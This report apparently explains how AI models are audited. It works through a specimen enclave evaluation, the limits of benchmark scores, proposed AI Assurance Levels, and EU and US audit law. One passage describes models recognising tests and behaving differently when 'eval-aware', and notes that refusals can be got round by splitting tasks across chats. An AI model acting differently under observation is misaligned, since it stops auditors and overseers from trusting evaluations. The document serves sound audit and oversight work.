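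> On 9 November 2026, an enclave ran Model A 3.1 on 1,000 private chemistry questions, with one attempt at each, and counted 700 correct answers (70%). It counted 12 refusals as wrong. If the questions are a random sample of their kind, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy on such questions is 67% to 73%. The developer published a hash of the weights on 1 November, before we uploaded the questions. We published hashes of the questions and the marking program on 2 November. The signed attestation covers all three hashes, the settings and the result. The temperature was 1.0, with 4,000 tokens per answer, no tools, no system prompt and no safety filters. We did not receive the weights, and the developer did not receive the questions. Only the two totals left the enclave. We could not read all of the developer's code. An automated check found that the hidden parts called only permitted functions,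 but code that passes this check could still change the answers to certain questions. The result also relies on the chip makers' keys and firmware, and assumes that the cloud company, which neither side owns, did not tamper with the machine. Nobody has read the individual answers, so we could not check for marking errors. We did not compare this model with the one customers use. The developer commented on a draft and redacted nothing.

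The enclave gives much better evidence about the weights and hides the questions from the developer, but the API test let the evaluator read every answer and recheck the marking. The two scores are also for different systems, because the API test included the developer's filters and system prompt.

If the developer redacted any passages, the evaluator should state in the report how many, why, and whether any conclusion depends on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, relevant executives and sometimes regulators, and giving the public a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. The evaluator can also supply a short version of the result, so that a press release doesn't omit the conditions: "Model A 3.1 answered 70% of 1,000 private questions correctly in our API test, but we could not confirm which weights it used."

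### Why a verified score can still mislead

An attestation or proof can show that a model produced certain answers, but not that the questions measure the risk. A model might answer 70% of written chemistry questions correctly and still be of little use to someone in a laboratory. Another might score poorly but help far more when it has a search engine and several days to work on a problem. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to check that a test measures what it claims to measure (construct validity) and that its conditions resemble real use (ecological validity).

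They also warn against drawing conclusions about a company from one part of it. A developer may have a well-controlled public model and a riskier one that only its staff use. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still cause harm when software splits the work across many chats. In both cases, a reader would be wrong to apply an accurate finding about the public model to the whole company.

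The evaluator may also have failed to draw out the model's full ability, a task called elicitation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* argues that limited access makes false negatives more likely, where the test misses a dangerous skill the model has. Too few attempts can also hide a skill. If a model completes a difficult attack in 2% of attempts, an evaluator who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no success (0.98¹⁰), while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one. The evaluator should report "no success in ten attempts" rather than claim that the model lacks the skill.

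Poor elicitation makes a score too low, so a score of 70% on a fresh test with sound marking is best read as the least the model can do. On a test of dangerous skills, a high score is therefore stronger evidence of danger than a low score is of safety.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research warned. Goyal and colleagues describe models as becoming "eval-aware". Hiding the questions from the developer doesn't solve this, because the model still receives them and may recognise them as a test. Unless the evaluator has evidence that the model behaves the same way elsewhere, the report should limit its claims about behaviour to test conditions.

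### The price of secret questions

A new private test may contain many faulty problems, as FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified both turned out to, and outsiders can't correct questions they aren't allowed to read.

If the answer key is wrong for 50 of the 1,000 questions and the model's answers never match the key's wrong answers, the highest possible score is 95%. The enclave would then sign a score of 70% for a model whose true accuracy is about 73.7% (0.70 / 0.95).

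The evaluator can have an independent expert check a random sample of the questions under a confidentiality agreement. If the expert checks 100 questions and finds no mistakes, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the questions are faulty. One more person sees the questions this way, but the developer does not. When the evaluator retires the test, it can publish all the questions, and anyone can use the earlier hash to confirm that the model answered these questions. Readers who find mistakes can then recalculate the score if someone has kept the individual answers, which the parties could store encrypted until then.

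### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. These are separate from the three access levels for evaluators (AL1 to AL3), despite the similar names. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | API access to several versions, with log-probabilities, reasoning and a switch for the filters; some internal documents; the company's formal statements | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
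| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; staff interviews; reruns of some internal tests; a check that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
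| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware attestation; destructive tests of sample chips; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | New methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes and careless practice, but they are less likely to find fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if major investment began soon.

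The levels are useful because an auditor has to state how far it relied on the company's word. Their main weakness is that each one combines access, duration, the auditor's independence and protection against deception in a single number. The double-blind run in the specimen has the black-box access of AAL-1 and the hardware attestation of AAL-4, but no staff interviews or records. Readers of an AAL-1 rating would not learn how well the run ties the score to the weights, but any higher rating would suggest that somebody had examined the company.

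Confidence also depends on the claim. Even a three-week API test can prove that a model can produce a harmful answer, because one repeatable example is enough. A claim that the company has no secret training runs is still open to doubt at AAL-3. A report would therefore do better to assign a level to each finding than to the whole audit.

A developer that passed an AAL-1 audit could also advertise itself as "audited", even though Brundage and colleagues concede that some standards in other fields wouldn't count such a limited engagement as an audit. Their independence rules are stricter at higher levels. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, which would exclude Accenture's current arrangement with Anthropic.

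The paper calls its descriptions of the levels preliminary sketches. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research. These organisations could gain influence or work if more developers had to undergo audits. That is a reason to test the levels on real audits before lawmakers adopt them.

### What the law asks for

A developer may be legally required to undergo an audit without having to give the auditor the model's weights. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission can request access through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. Weights aren't named in the article, though "technical means" could cover access to a model's internals.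 Only the Commission and its experts have this power, so an evaluator hired by the developer can't use it.

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code doesn't define "appropriate", so it gives evaluators no clear right to access weights or activations. Even *Expanding External Access* includes white-box access only in its highest access level.

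Illinois SB 315 will require independent audits from January 2028. The duty to commission an audit doesn't determine what the auditor may access, so an auditor working under the law should still have the contract name the weights, activations or other internals it needs. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues note that its narrow definition of such incidents didn't cover the Hugging Face breach. Auditors in California therefore can't rely on official reports to learn about every serious incident.

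The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two kinds of audit. A developer would need an annual audit if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would check whether the company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

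Both kinds of auditor would get access to records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for their work. The access clauses don't mention weights, although the bill defines "model weight" and uses the term elsewhere. An auditor could argue that "systems" includes the weights, and a developer could reply that the auditor doesn't need them. Developers could also impose security rules. For the annual audit, these could require auditors to read documents only on the company's premises and forbid them to take notes.

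The verification organisation would have to report any material limit on its access, and its lead assessor would have to certify that the report omits nothing material. The bill defines acceptable mitigation by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the organisation would also have to make that judgement, and it could not do so from a benchmark score alone.

The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). OpenAI supports mandatory independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a 19 November outline that would instead keep more protective state laws,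 but the sponsors had not published a matching text a week later. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.
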